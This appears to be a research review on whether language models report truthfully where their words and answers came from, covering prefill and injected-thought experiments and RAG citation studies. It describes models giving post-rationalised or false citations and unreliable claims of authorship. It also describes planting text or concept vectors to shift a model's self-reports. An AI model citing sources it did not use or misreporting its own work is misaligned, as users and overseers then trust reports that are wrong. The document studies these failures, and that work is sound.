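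Asking a language model whether it or the user wrote certain words is different from asking whether an answer came from a document or from memory. When a model reads that Tokyo is France's capital and answers "Tokyo", the model wrote the word but the document supplied the information. Questions about who wrote the words are easier to score, because the experimenter always knows who wrote them.

Ranjan and colleagues gave the word-pair test to six open-weight models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, each in a standard form and a form trained to run at lower numerical precision (QAT). The others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. None of the six is close to today's best models in capability. In half the trials, the user supplied two related words and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the user supplied one word and a blank, and the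 model chose a word to fill it. The model then had to label the second word "external" (from the user) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

### Asking straight away

In the first experiment, the source question came either in the same turn as the word pair or two turns later. Each model did 144 trials of each kind in each format. The models identified their own words 100% of the time and the user's words between 47.9% and 100% of the time.

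The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt contains either a word or a blank, and anyone who reads it can tell who supplied the second word. A model that always answered "internal" would also get 100% on its own words. The lowest score on the user's words, 47.9%, came from the standard Gemma 3 12B when the tasks were spread over several turns. Averaged with the model's 100% on its own words, this gives a balanced accuracy of 74%, although Ranjan and colleagues describe the 47.9% as chance level. The model could partly tell the two kinds of word apart but was strongly biased towards answering "internal".

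Many of the errors began with miscopying. Suppose the user supplies "bed" and "pillow" and the model writes "sleep" instead of "pillow". If it then reports "internal", the experimenters count an error, even though the model came up with "sleep" itself. When Gemma 3 12B did everything in one turn, it miscopied 63.2% of the user's words. Across all the models, the odds of a correct source report were about 98% lower for miscopied words. Some of these errors are arguably true reports, and Ranjan and colleagues accept that the question is badly posed in such cases.

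Miscopying doesn't explain all the misattributions, however. With the tasks spread over several turns, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10.4% of the user's words, but of the 129 words it copied correctly, it attributed just 53.5% to the user. In the one-turn format, it attributed all 53 correctly copied words to the user.

### Asking after a delay

In the second experiment, each model completed a block of 10 or 20 word pairs before any source questions. For each question, the model saw only the first word of a pair and had to report where the second had come from. The pairs were in the same conversation, so the model could in principle find the answer there. In half the runs, the model received feedback on each reply. The experiment produced 72,000 source reports.

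| | User's words reported correctly | Model's own words reported correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models were much more accurate about the user's words than about their own. Ranjan and colleagues relate this to Johnson and Raye's theory that things perceived leave more detailed memories, but a bias towards answering "external" (supplied by the user) would produce the same pattern. A model that could not tell the sources apart and answered "external" 69% of the time would get 69% of the user's words right and 31% of its own. The six models answered "external" for 76.3% of the user's words and 61.5% of their own, so only the difference of about 15 percentage points reflects any ability to tell the sources apart. The QAT version of Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case, attributing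 all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs without feedback.

Signal detection theory separates bias from the ability to tell the sources apart. It assumes that the evidence that the model produced a word varies from word to word, following one bell curve for the model's words and another of equal width for the user's. The model answers "internal" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

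Let *H* be the share of its own words that the model reports as "internal", and *F* the share of the user's words that it wrongly reports as "internal". Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A model that can't tell the sources apart has *H* = *F*, so its *d*′ is 0 however biased it is. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to answer "internal".

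Without feedback, the averages in the table give *H* = 0.385 and *F* = 0.237. Their *z* values are −0.293 and −0.717, so *d*′ is 0.42 and *c* is about 0.5. With feedback, *d*′ is 0.33 and *c* is almost exactly 0. On these averages, feedback removed the bias towards "external" but did not make the models better at telling the sources apart.

Averaging hides large differences between models. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated *d*′ separately for each run, most models were close to 0 without feedback, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. The 2.01 is a good score, because each short run tested only five words of each kind, and the correction used to keep perfect scores finite limits *d*′ to about 2.8 in those runs. They suggest that performance depends on the number of weights a model uses at once, because Llama 4 did worse despite being larger in total, and it uses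 only some of its weights for each token. But only one model succeeded, so the cause could equally be something else about Llama 3.3.

### What feedback did to accuracy and confidence

The feedback showed whether the model's last reply was right. During the first block it also identified the previous trial's type, so the conversation contained the answers to the later questions in a second, more explicit form. In the short runs, Llama 3.3's *d*′ improved slightly, from 2.01 to 2.28. The standard Gemma 3 12B's *d*′ fell to −0.95.

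An unbiased model with a *d*′ of −0.95 would be right only about 32% of the time. Forgetting can't explain this, because a model that had lost all information about the source would have a *d*′ around 0. Gemma 3 12B apparently had some information about the source but used it the wrong way round, so reversing its answers would have made them better than chance. The reason is unclear. The model may have tended to repeat the source named in the last feedback message, but that alone wouldn't explain so low a score. With five words of each kind in random order, the next word has the same source as the last one four times in nine, so this habit would still give 44% correct answers.

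After the delay, confidence ratings didn't help identify errors, although the models had been more confident when they were right in the first experiment. The average difference in confidence between right and wrong reports within a run was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. This average combines runs without feedback, where the models were 0.06 points more confident when right, and runs with feedback, where they were 0.06 points more confident when wrong. Ratings varied far more between models than between right and wrong reports.

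Even Llama 3.3, the most accurate model, gave misleading confidence ratings. In the short runs with feedback, it was usually more confident in its wrong reports than in its right ones (AUROC 0.34). This was partly because its confidence differed between the user's words and its own. Among the user's words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to whether it was right.

### Whether the earlier pairs were still in the prompt

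The delayed test makes sense only if the models could still see the word pairs. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, and left the context length (the maximum number of tokens a model can take in) at Ollama's default. As FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error when a conversation exceeds the context length, though it keeps system messages where it can. In this experiment, the oldest messages contain the word pairs.

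Ollama's default context length depends on the version. An older edition of its *FAQ* gives 2,048 tokens, and a note on a code change by tidely in *ollama* records an increase to 4,096 in version 0.6.7. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the current default ranges from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory. Ranjan and colleagues don't say which version or graphics cards they used.

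The published prompts allow a rough estimate of conversation length. A trial takes about 50 tokens without feedback and 150 with it. The longer conversations, with 20 pairs and 20 questions, would take about 2,000 tokens without feedback and 6,000 with it, plus the instructions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, only the short conversations without feedback would likely fit. A limit of 4,096 would cut off the long conversations with feedback, and a limit of 32,000 would cut off none.

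Lost messages are therefore unlikely to explain the main result. Most models were already close to a *d*′ of 0 in the short conversations without feedback, where Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 on the same material. Lost messages also can't explain why Gemma 3 12B scored so far below chance. But they may have lowered some scores in the long conversations with feedback. Llama 4, for example, improved steadily over the short conversations and got sharply worse over the long ones. Word pairs dropping out of the prompt would cause that, but models also tend to do worse with longer prompts even when nothing is missing.

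Apart from this uncertainty, the experiment tests how well models look things up in their own conversation. A person with the full transcript would get every question right, so a high score wouldn't require access to the model's internal workings. Most of the models missed information that was in the transcript.

### Putting a word in the model's reply

In a harder test, the transcript doesn't show who supplied the words. Some interfaces let a user *prefill* a model's reply, which means writing part of it in advance. The prefilled text has the same format as text the model wrote.

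In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether nine Claude models could tell when someone else had supplied a word in their reply. He gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it brought to mind. He then filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

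They could have worked this out by noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with a painting. To find out whether they also used earlier internal states, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activations:

1. He recorded the model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread".
2. He subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. The difference is a *concept vector*, a direction in the activations that stands for bread.
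3. He added this vector to the activations while the model processed the sentence about the painting.
4. He left the planted word "bread" in the reply and asked the same question as before.

The model was now more likely to say it had meant to say "bread". It sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply disowned the word. To check that the effect depended on a match with the prefilled word, Lindsey also planted the concept of a random other word. Planting the right concept later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, didn't have a similar effect. The concept therefore has to be present before the prefilled word, so the model isn't simply more willing to accept "bread" whenever the concept of bread is active. Lindsey also checked that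 the model could still copy out the original sentence.

The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Lindsey shows the rates in charts without giving exact numbers. To compare models, he used each model's largest drop in denials across all the layers and strengths he tried. Picking the best of many settings, each with only 50 trials, makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is.

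As with the cache transplants by Afendulev and colleagues, the model's report depended on something outside the transcript, and the intervention made the report false. Lindsey thinks the model compares the word in its reply with a stored intention, meaning its earlier prediction of what it would say. But the vector also changed how the model represented the sentence, so the model could have arrived at "bread" without using a stored intention, by working out again from the altered activations which word the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey notes that other explanations lie between these two. The experiment rules out only that the model relies on the words alone.

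### Checking the reply against a plan

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test with Llama 3.1 70B that used only activations the model had produced naturally. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its reply with "Haggis is". The model finished the answer and then reported whether the beginning had been prefilled. On five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. These probabilities aren't typical, because the researchers chose the five topics on which short prefills reliably led to detection.

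They then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen a food freely and the researchers put in the vectors from the haggis request, it wrongly reported a prefill. This happened on all eight topics they tried, although the timing of the replacement mattered for some.

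The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the request's vectors when it reports, not while it writes the answer. By contrast, Afendulev and colleagues found that replacing a document after the answer changed no reports. But the question's vectors accounted for most of the effect in their transplants too, so the two results are compatible.

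G. and Lindsey conclude that the request's vectors contain the model's plan for its answer, such as which food it will choose. However, the new vectors also contain a different request. After a request to describe haggis, an answer about pizza looks wrong and an answer about haggis looks normal. The model may be checking whether its answer fits the request, without referring to a plan. The runs without replacement are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". To flag it, the model needs information about which food it would have chosen, either stored or worked out again.

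### Noticing that something was planted

Lindsey also told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if Claude said yes before the injected concept had appeared in its text, and then named the concept. If the concept had appeared first, Claude could have inferred the injection from its own writing.

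At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly available Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where no concept was planted. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

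To succeed at this test, a model must notice that a concept has been planted and then name it. Lederman and Mahowald separated these two steps in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They repeated the test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts, and varied the layer at which they planted the concepts.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said that a thought was present, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
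| Named it correctly, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms with nothing planted | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates leave out incoherent replies, which are common when the planted vector is strong. The control samples are also small, so 0 false alarms in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The wrong names were mostly unrelated to the planted concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, above all apples. If they had access to the content of the planted concept, even their wrong guesses should be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that the models detect only that something is unusual, and that a correct name comes later because the planted vector pushes the model towards writing about that concept.

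Three further experiments support this. When the researchers placed the concept word earlier in the conversation, Qwen named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often but detected the vector only up to 11.4 points more often. When they stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for vectors added in the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in Qwen's replies than wrong guesses, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12.

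Some of the detections may not be real. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. Even at a layer and strength where it distinguished itself from other models, in 29% of coherent replies it reported feeling as if it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so the vector does more than make it more likely to say yes to any question, but a "yes" alone is weak evidence that the model has detected anything.

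Models do seem to have some access to content. Lindsey's prefill test looked for an effect specific to the concept that matched the word in the reply, and G. and Lindsey changed models' reports by changing the topic of a request. Judging whether a given word fits earlier activations may be easier than naming an unknown concept, just as people find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. The two abilities also seem to use different parts of the model. In Opus 4.1, the layer that worked best for detecting planted thoughts was about two thirds of the way through the model. That layer had no effect in the prefill test, where the best layer was just over halfway.

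### Reports that an answer was the model's own

These experiments suggest that when a model says an answer was its own, it is often reporting how well the answer fits what it would have said. These reports are usually right, because most of the text in a model's replies is its own and resembles what it would write. They are unreliable when someone else's text fits well or the model's own text fits badly.

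Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with more natural text. They asked models to choose between options such as indie and blockbuster games, kept the questions on which a model always made the same choice, and planted reasoning or answers in its replies. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text was a prefill, with "me" and "not me" as the options. When the planted text argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 9–35% of the time, depending on the kind of text. It never answered "not me" when the text was its own, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%.

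When Opus 4.5 said "not me" in this test, it was right, but its "me" answers were weak evidence that it had written the text. If half the texts had been planted, those answers would have been right only 52–61% of the time. The smaller models in the word-pair test had the opposite bias and attributed most of their own words to the user. Even so, without feedback, they were right only about 62% of the time when they claimed a word as their own. Since the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task, a reader can't correct for it without testing the particular model.

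Detection also depends on how the question is worded. When Wang and colleagues used the most helpful prompts, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of planted reasoning. Warning models about prefills raised detection too, but it also increased how often they denied writing their own text. A model that scores low may therefore have information about where the text came from that it doesn't use in its report.

The cues behind the reports are often superficial. Claude models detected planted reasoning much more easily when another model had reworded it. Three of the four models that performed above chance were better at detection when the text went against their usual choice. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to identify successful work as their own than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting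 marks that the test software had added to some messages also changed the results. Another reader who knew a model's style and preferences could use many of the same cues, so a model doesn't need privileged access to identify its own work correctly.

User-supplied text is hardest for a model to identify when it matches what the model would have written. If a user prefills "Paris" as the capital of France, the word matches in content and probably in style. These experiments give no evidence that the model could reliably report that it did not write the word. Even if the model did write "Paris" and correctly said so, that would not show whether the information came from a document or from memory.

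## Citations as reports of where an answer came from

Many AI systems search for documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system puts the passages it finds into the prompt, and the model cites them by number at the end of its sentences, as in "[2]". Most people see a model's reports about its sources as citations like these, because they appear without anyone asking.

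According to Abbas and colleagues, a citation implies both that the passage supports the sentence and that the passage produced it. Only the second is a source report, but developers do present citations that way. In *c4ai command r plus*, Cohere Labs describes the citations of Command R+, a model trained for RAG, as indicating "the source of the information". But according to the same page, the model by default decides which documents to cite, then writes the whole answer, and only then inserts the citations. The model may well have used those documents while writing, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

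Readers rarely check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions, although relevant links raised trust further. They moved the mouse over a citation to see its address for only 9.8% of the answers that had one. The researchers found the relevant links by searching the web for the finished answer, so even those links were not where the answers came from. The ratings measure overall trust, so they don't show whether people thought the answers came from the links or just that the links supported them.

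### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also helped cause the model to make it. A post-rationalised citation is correct but unfaithful. When a model answers from memory, they argue, it should name itself as the source or leave the citation out. Methods that check only whether passages support statements don't reward a model for doing this. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can score well on them by citing freely, whether or not its answer depended on the passages.

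Wallat and colleagues made the first measurement of post-rationalisation, using Command R+ and questions that Wikipedia can answer. Their test rests on the idea that adding irrelevant text shouldn't move a faithful citation if the answer stays the same:

1. The model reads five passages and answers with citations. For example, it says that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin and cites a passage about penguins' height.
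2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and paste them at the end of a different passage.
3. They ask again and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

The pasted words have nothing to do with size, so a model that cites them has presumably matched words rather than identified evidence. When the researchers altered a random passage, Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% when the altered passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of cases where the new answer didn't repeat the words.

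The 57% is the rate at which Command R+'s citations move after someone plants matching words in a passage on the same subject, not the share of its ordinary citations that are post-rationalised.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. They asked how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

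attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The attributable rates were 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the rate is 79–90% with planting and 100% without it, so the high planted rate isn't evidence that planting increased citations. If only citations for the sentence in question count, the effect is 11–20 percentage points.

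Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The test could detect a change of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. This result is unsurprising because the agents earned the same reward whichever passage they cited.

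One of Khan and Bhuyan's cases shows a limit of the planting test. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the prompt. So the citation doesn't reliably show which source the answer came from. The model may still have taken the answer from the article and chosen the citation separately by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, that the model may have been following an instruction to answer only from the passages, since the cartoon summary now contained the words.

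### Following one date through a substitution

To find out whether the answer itself came from memory, the experimenter has to change what the passages state. Abbas and colleagues call their version of this check *counterfactual value substitution*. One of their examples is the question "Who plays Snowman in Smokey and the Bandit?":

1. Qwen2.5-7B reads five passages and writes an answer that mentions the year of the film, 1977.
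2. A program finds that "1977" is in both the answer and the passages. It also checks that the year isn't in the question, where the model could read it whatever the passages say.
3. The program changes 1977 to 1952 everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again. It still gives 1977, names Jerry Reed as the actor, and cites passages 2, 4 and 5.
5. Since no passage now contains 1977, the program labels the claim as coming from memory. If the model had written 1952, the label would have been "document". If it had given neither year, the claim would have received no label.

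The citation is false as a report of where the date came from. It may be true for the name of the actor who played Snowman, which the user asked about and the program didn't change. The citation covers the whole sentence, but the label covers only the number in it, so the case counts as a failure even if the citation is right for the actor's name.

When the passages dated the first iPhone's release to 1967, the same model gave that date and cited two of the passages. The answer is absurd, but the citations correctly show where the date came from.

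### How often the cited claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied this procedure to six open-weight models, using 800 questions per model from ASQA, a set of questions that need fairly long factual answers. This gave them between 417 and 500 labeled claims per model.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Document claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
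| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The last two columns are the most direct evidence about source reports. If the models reported their sources accurately, they would cite passages for document claims and leave memory claims uncited. The four models above 1.5B cited passages for 89–100% of their memory claims, within a few points of the rate for document claims, so readers can infer almost nothing from a citation about where the date came from. The two smallest models cited less for both kinds of claim, probably because they were worse at following the format.

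The first column is harder to interpret because its values depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. The figures in the table come from shifts of 18 to 40 years. With Qwen2.5-14B, the share from memory was 8.5% for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 17.6% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest shift comes closest to measuring where claims come from.

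The number of worked examples in the prompt also mattered. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four, while the number of passages retrieved made no clear difference. It is uncertain whether the results hold for other kinds of text. The rates on two further sets of questions were 4.5% and 2.4%, but these are based on four and three memory claims, respectively.

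An error in the first version of the procedure had also inflated the rates, roughly doubling some of them. The program changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that took "2016" from the title would count as answering from memory. People who checked the cases without seeing the program's labels noticed the error, which explained 15 of their 18 disagreements with the program. After the researchers changed the titles too and excluded cases where the value was in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

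Three graduate students then judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers under the corrected procedure, without seeing the labels. Each agreed with the program on 77–82% of the items, about as often as they agreed with one another (75–81%). Their majority verdict differed from the program's on 20 items. The program had labeled 18 of these "document" where the students chose "memory", and in 15 of those 18 the model had repeated the passage's date while disputing it.

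### Why checking for support misses the problem

The standard automatic check for citations uses an *entailment* model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low entailment scores identify claims from memory. Across the six models, the AUROC was 0.45–0.55, about the level of guessing. Three other entailment models did no better overall.

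In ordinary use, a model that remembers a date and then looks for something to cite will choose a passage that agrees with it, so the claim passes a check of whether the passage supports it. Worledge and colleagues observe that the same passages would support the same text if a different model had written it. A check that reads only the sentence and the passage therefore can't tell whether this particular model used the passage.

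Abbas and colleagues give this as the reason for their result, but it doesn't fully explain it. The passages in their experiment had been altered, so when Qwen2.5-7B wrote "1977" from memory, the passages it cited gave a different year and didn't support the claim. None of the passages it cited for its 35 memory claims contained the value it gave, whereas 96.5% of its cited document claims had a passage that did. Searching the cited passages for the value would have separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of about 98%. The entailment model didn't detect the contradiction, and on average it scored the memory claims higher than the document claims (0.33 against 0.21).

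So the experiment showed that entailment models can overlook a changed number in a passage on the right subject. The argument about post-rationalisation is sound, but it applies to unaltered passages, where searching for the number would also fail because they contain the remembered date.

### Detectors that compare answers with and without the passages

Other detectors use the model's own probabilities. The best ones look at the position of the disputed value and measure how much the passages change the model's prediction there. One version uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

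*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose that without the passages a model thinks four dates equally likely. Its entropy is then 2 bits. If the passages make it almost certain of one date, the entropy drops by nearly 2 bits, which suggests that the date came from the passages. If the model was already almost certain, the passages change little, and the detector marks the claim as a likely case of memory.

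This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. A similar comparison applied to the whole sentence gave about 0.7, presumably because most of the words have nothing to do with the date. Methods that delete passages and measure how far the answer's probability falls did worse. ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The detector's success, though, mostly reflects whether the model already knew the date. When Abbas and colleagues measured the model's certainty with the passages present, it was useless for finding memory claims. Without the passages, certainty alone worked almost as well as the full comparison in most of the models.

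Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the altered passages, though, even when it could produce the original value without them. Memory was the source of 13.2% of the claims whose original value it could produce, compared with 2.9% of the claims whose value it couldn't. Prior knowledge therefore makes memory a more likely source, but it remains unlikely. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when the researchers tested it only on values the model already knew. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures what the model knew, not what it used. A model could also report its sources by judging whether it would have known the answer anyway, and its reports would then fail in the same cases.

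The detector isn't ready for practical use either. It has to be told which number to examine. When it scanned all the numbers in an answer instead, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Because memory claims are rare, at most 45% of its flags were right for any model. If missing a memory claim counts three times as much as a false flag, using the detector would reduce the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by no more than 7% for the other five models. These tests used only output probabilities, and probes trained on a model's activations might do better.

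### When the model gives both dates

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false answer from the altered passages but questioned it, which the procedure hadn't allowed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, with passages altered to say 2029, it gave a date in 2029, cited two passages, and warned that this "could be an error in the provided information". Abbas and colleagues counted a case as *conflict-flagged* if the answer contained both the false value and the true one and objected to the source. This happened in 140 of Qwen2.5-14B's records (25.7%), five of Llama-3.1-8B's, one of Qwen2.5-7B's, and none of the smaller models'.

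The researchers label these claims "document" because the answer states the passage's value. The 140 cases make up more than a third of Qwen2.5-14B's document claims, and leaving them out would raise the model's share of memory claims from 13.3% to 20.0%. The students who checked the labels tended to call such answers "memory".

Neither label fits well, because the answer draws on both sources. As source reports, these answers are arguably the most honest in the experiment. The citation correctly identifies the source of the false date, and the objection shows that the model has other information. A user who reads the objection knows to check the date, which a citation alone would not prompt them to do.

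However, the objection is an incomplete report of the answer's source. An answer counted if it contained the true value and an objection, even if it didn't say that the true value came from training. The model could also object without knowing anything about how it reached its answer. Anyone who knows when *Jersey Shore* ended could read the passages and make the same objection. In a few cases even that knowledge wasn't necessary, because the altered date was in the future, but about four fifths of the flagged cases involved an ordinary year.

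These remarks also depend on the conflict being noticeable. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 43 cases when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 193 when they moved them by more than a century. When the passages agree with the model's memory, there is no conflict to flag, so the reader gets an ordinary citation whether or not the model used the passage.

### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find out what triggers a citation. For example, they gave it the one-sentence document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. They instructed the model to cite the document if it used it, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if the document was irrelevant, and never to cite information it hadn't taken from the document. In a second run, the document was an unrelated sentence of the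 same form. After "Kampala", the model could open a square bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measures how far its preference moves:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. For example, this preference might be 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the irrelevant run raises the −4 to −2, the score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25, so that component alone restores a quarter of the difference.

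No single component controlled citation. The process seemed to start with a match between names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the model then passed information about it to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question had the same words in both runs, exchanging the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Corrupting the most important attention head in those layers (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any one head recovered only 10–30%. Citation was therefore easier to disrupt than to produce, as it would be if the model had to satisfy several conditions before citing.

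Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to a faithful citation. It had some effect in the later layers but wasn't among the most decisive influences. They suggest that the model may cite by a shallow rule, roughly "the document mentions the subject of the question", which runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

This agrees with the cache transplants by Afendulev and colleagues, where the source report depended mostly on the vectors for the question, not the answer. In both experiments, the model seems to judge the document's relevance before it writes the answer, and its later report reflects that judgement. Such a report would usually be right, because a model tends to use a relevant document. It would be wrong when the model answers from memory despite having a relevant document, as with the citations to altered passages.

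The evidence for two separate processes is weaker. To find the answer in the document, the model also has to match "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document, so the answer and the citation could both depend on the same match. The researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they couldn't check how far the two processes overlap. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help test the shallow rule, but they compared a document containing the answer with an unrelated one.

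Their interventions do show that citations can change without the answer changing. Strengthening the citation-favouring components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether answers were correct. Weakening the components that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But across the full set of questions, strengthening the citation-favouring components also produced slightly more citations to irrelevant documents. This suggests that they reflect a general readiness to cite, which would make them a poor guide to whether a particular citation is true.

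### Naming the most influential document

When the context contains several documents, the model also has to identify which one its answer came from. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The model saw web paragraphs arguing for each answer and had to name the paragraph whose removal would most affect its decision.

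Naphade found the correct reply by *leave-one-out* analysis, which removes each document in turn and measures how much the model's probability of answering "yes" changes:

*k* = argmax<sub>j</sub> | P(Yes | *q*, *D* without *d*<sub>j</sub>) − P(Yes | *q*, *D*) |

*q* is the question, *D* is the full set of documents, and *d*<sub>j</sub> is the document removed. "Argmax" picks the document whose removal causes the largest change. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.70 with all three documents, and 0.68, 0.45 or 0.74 when the first, second or third is removed. The changes are 0.02, 0.25 and 0.04, so the second document is the most influential, and the model is right only if it names that one.

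Llama-3.1-70B was right on 26% of the 200 questions, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is better than guessing at random. Questions in the full dataset have an average of 9.2 documents, so random guesses would be right about 11% of the time, or somewhat more because the number of documents varies.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Someone reading the documents could pick the most persuasive one, or the one that differs most from the others, and might well reach 26% without knowing how the model works. Naphade doesn't report how well such a reader would do, so the result doesn't show that the model has any special knowledge of what influenced it.

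The strict scoring could also understate the model's accuracy. By Naphade's measure, the full set of documents shifted Llama-3.1-70B's probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.0074. For many questions, the most influential document may therefore have had barely more effect than the next, yet naming the runner-up counts as a complete failure. If two documents make the same decisive point, removing either one may change almost nothing because the other is still there. Leave-one-out would then rank a less important third document above both. The model also had no option to answer that none of the documents mattered, which may often have been the most accurate report given how little they shifted its probabilities.

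## Whether models admit taking an answer from a hint in the prompt

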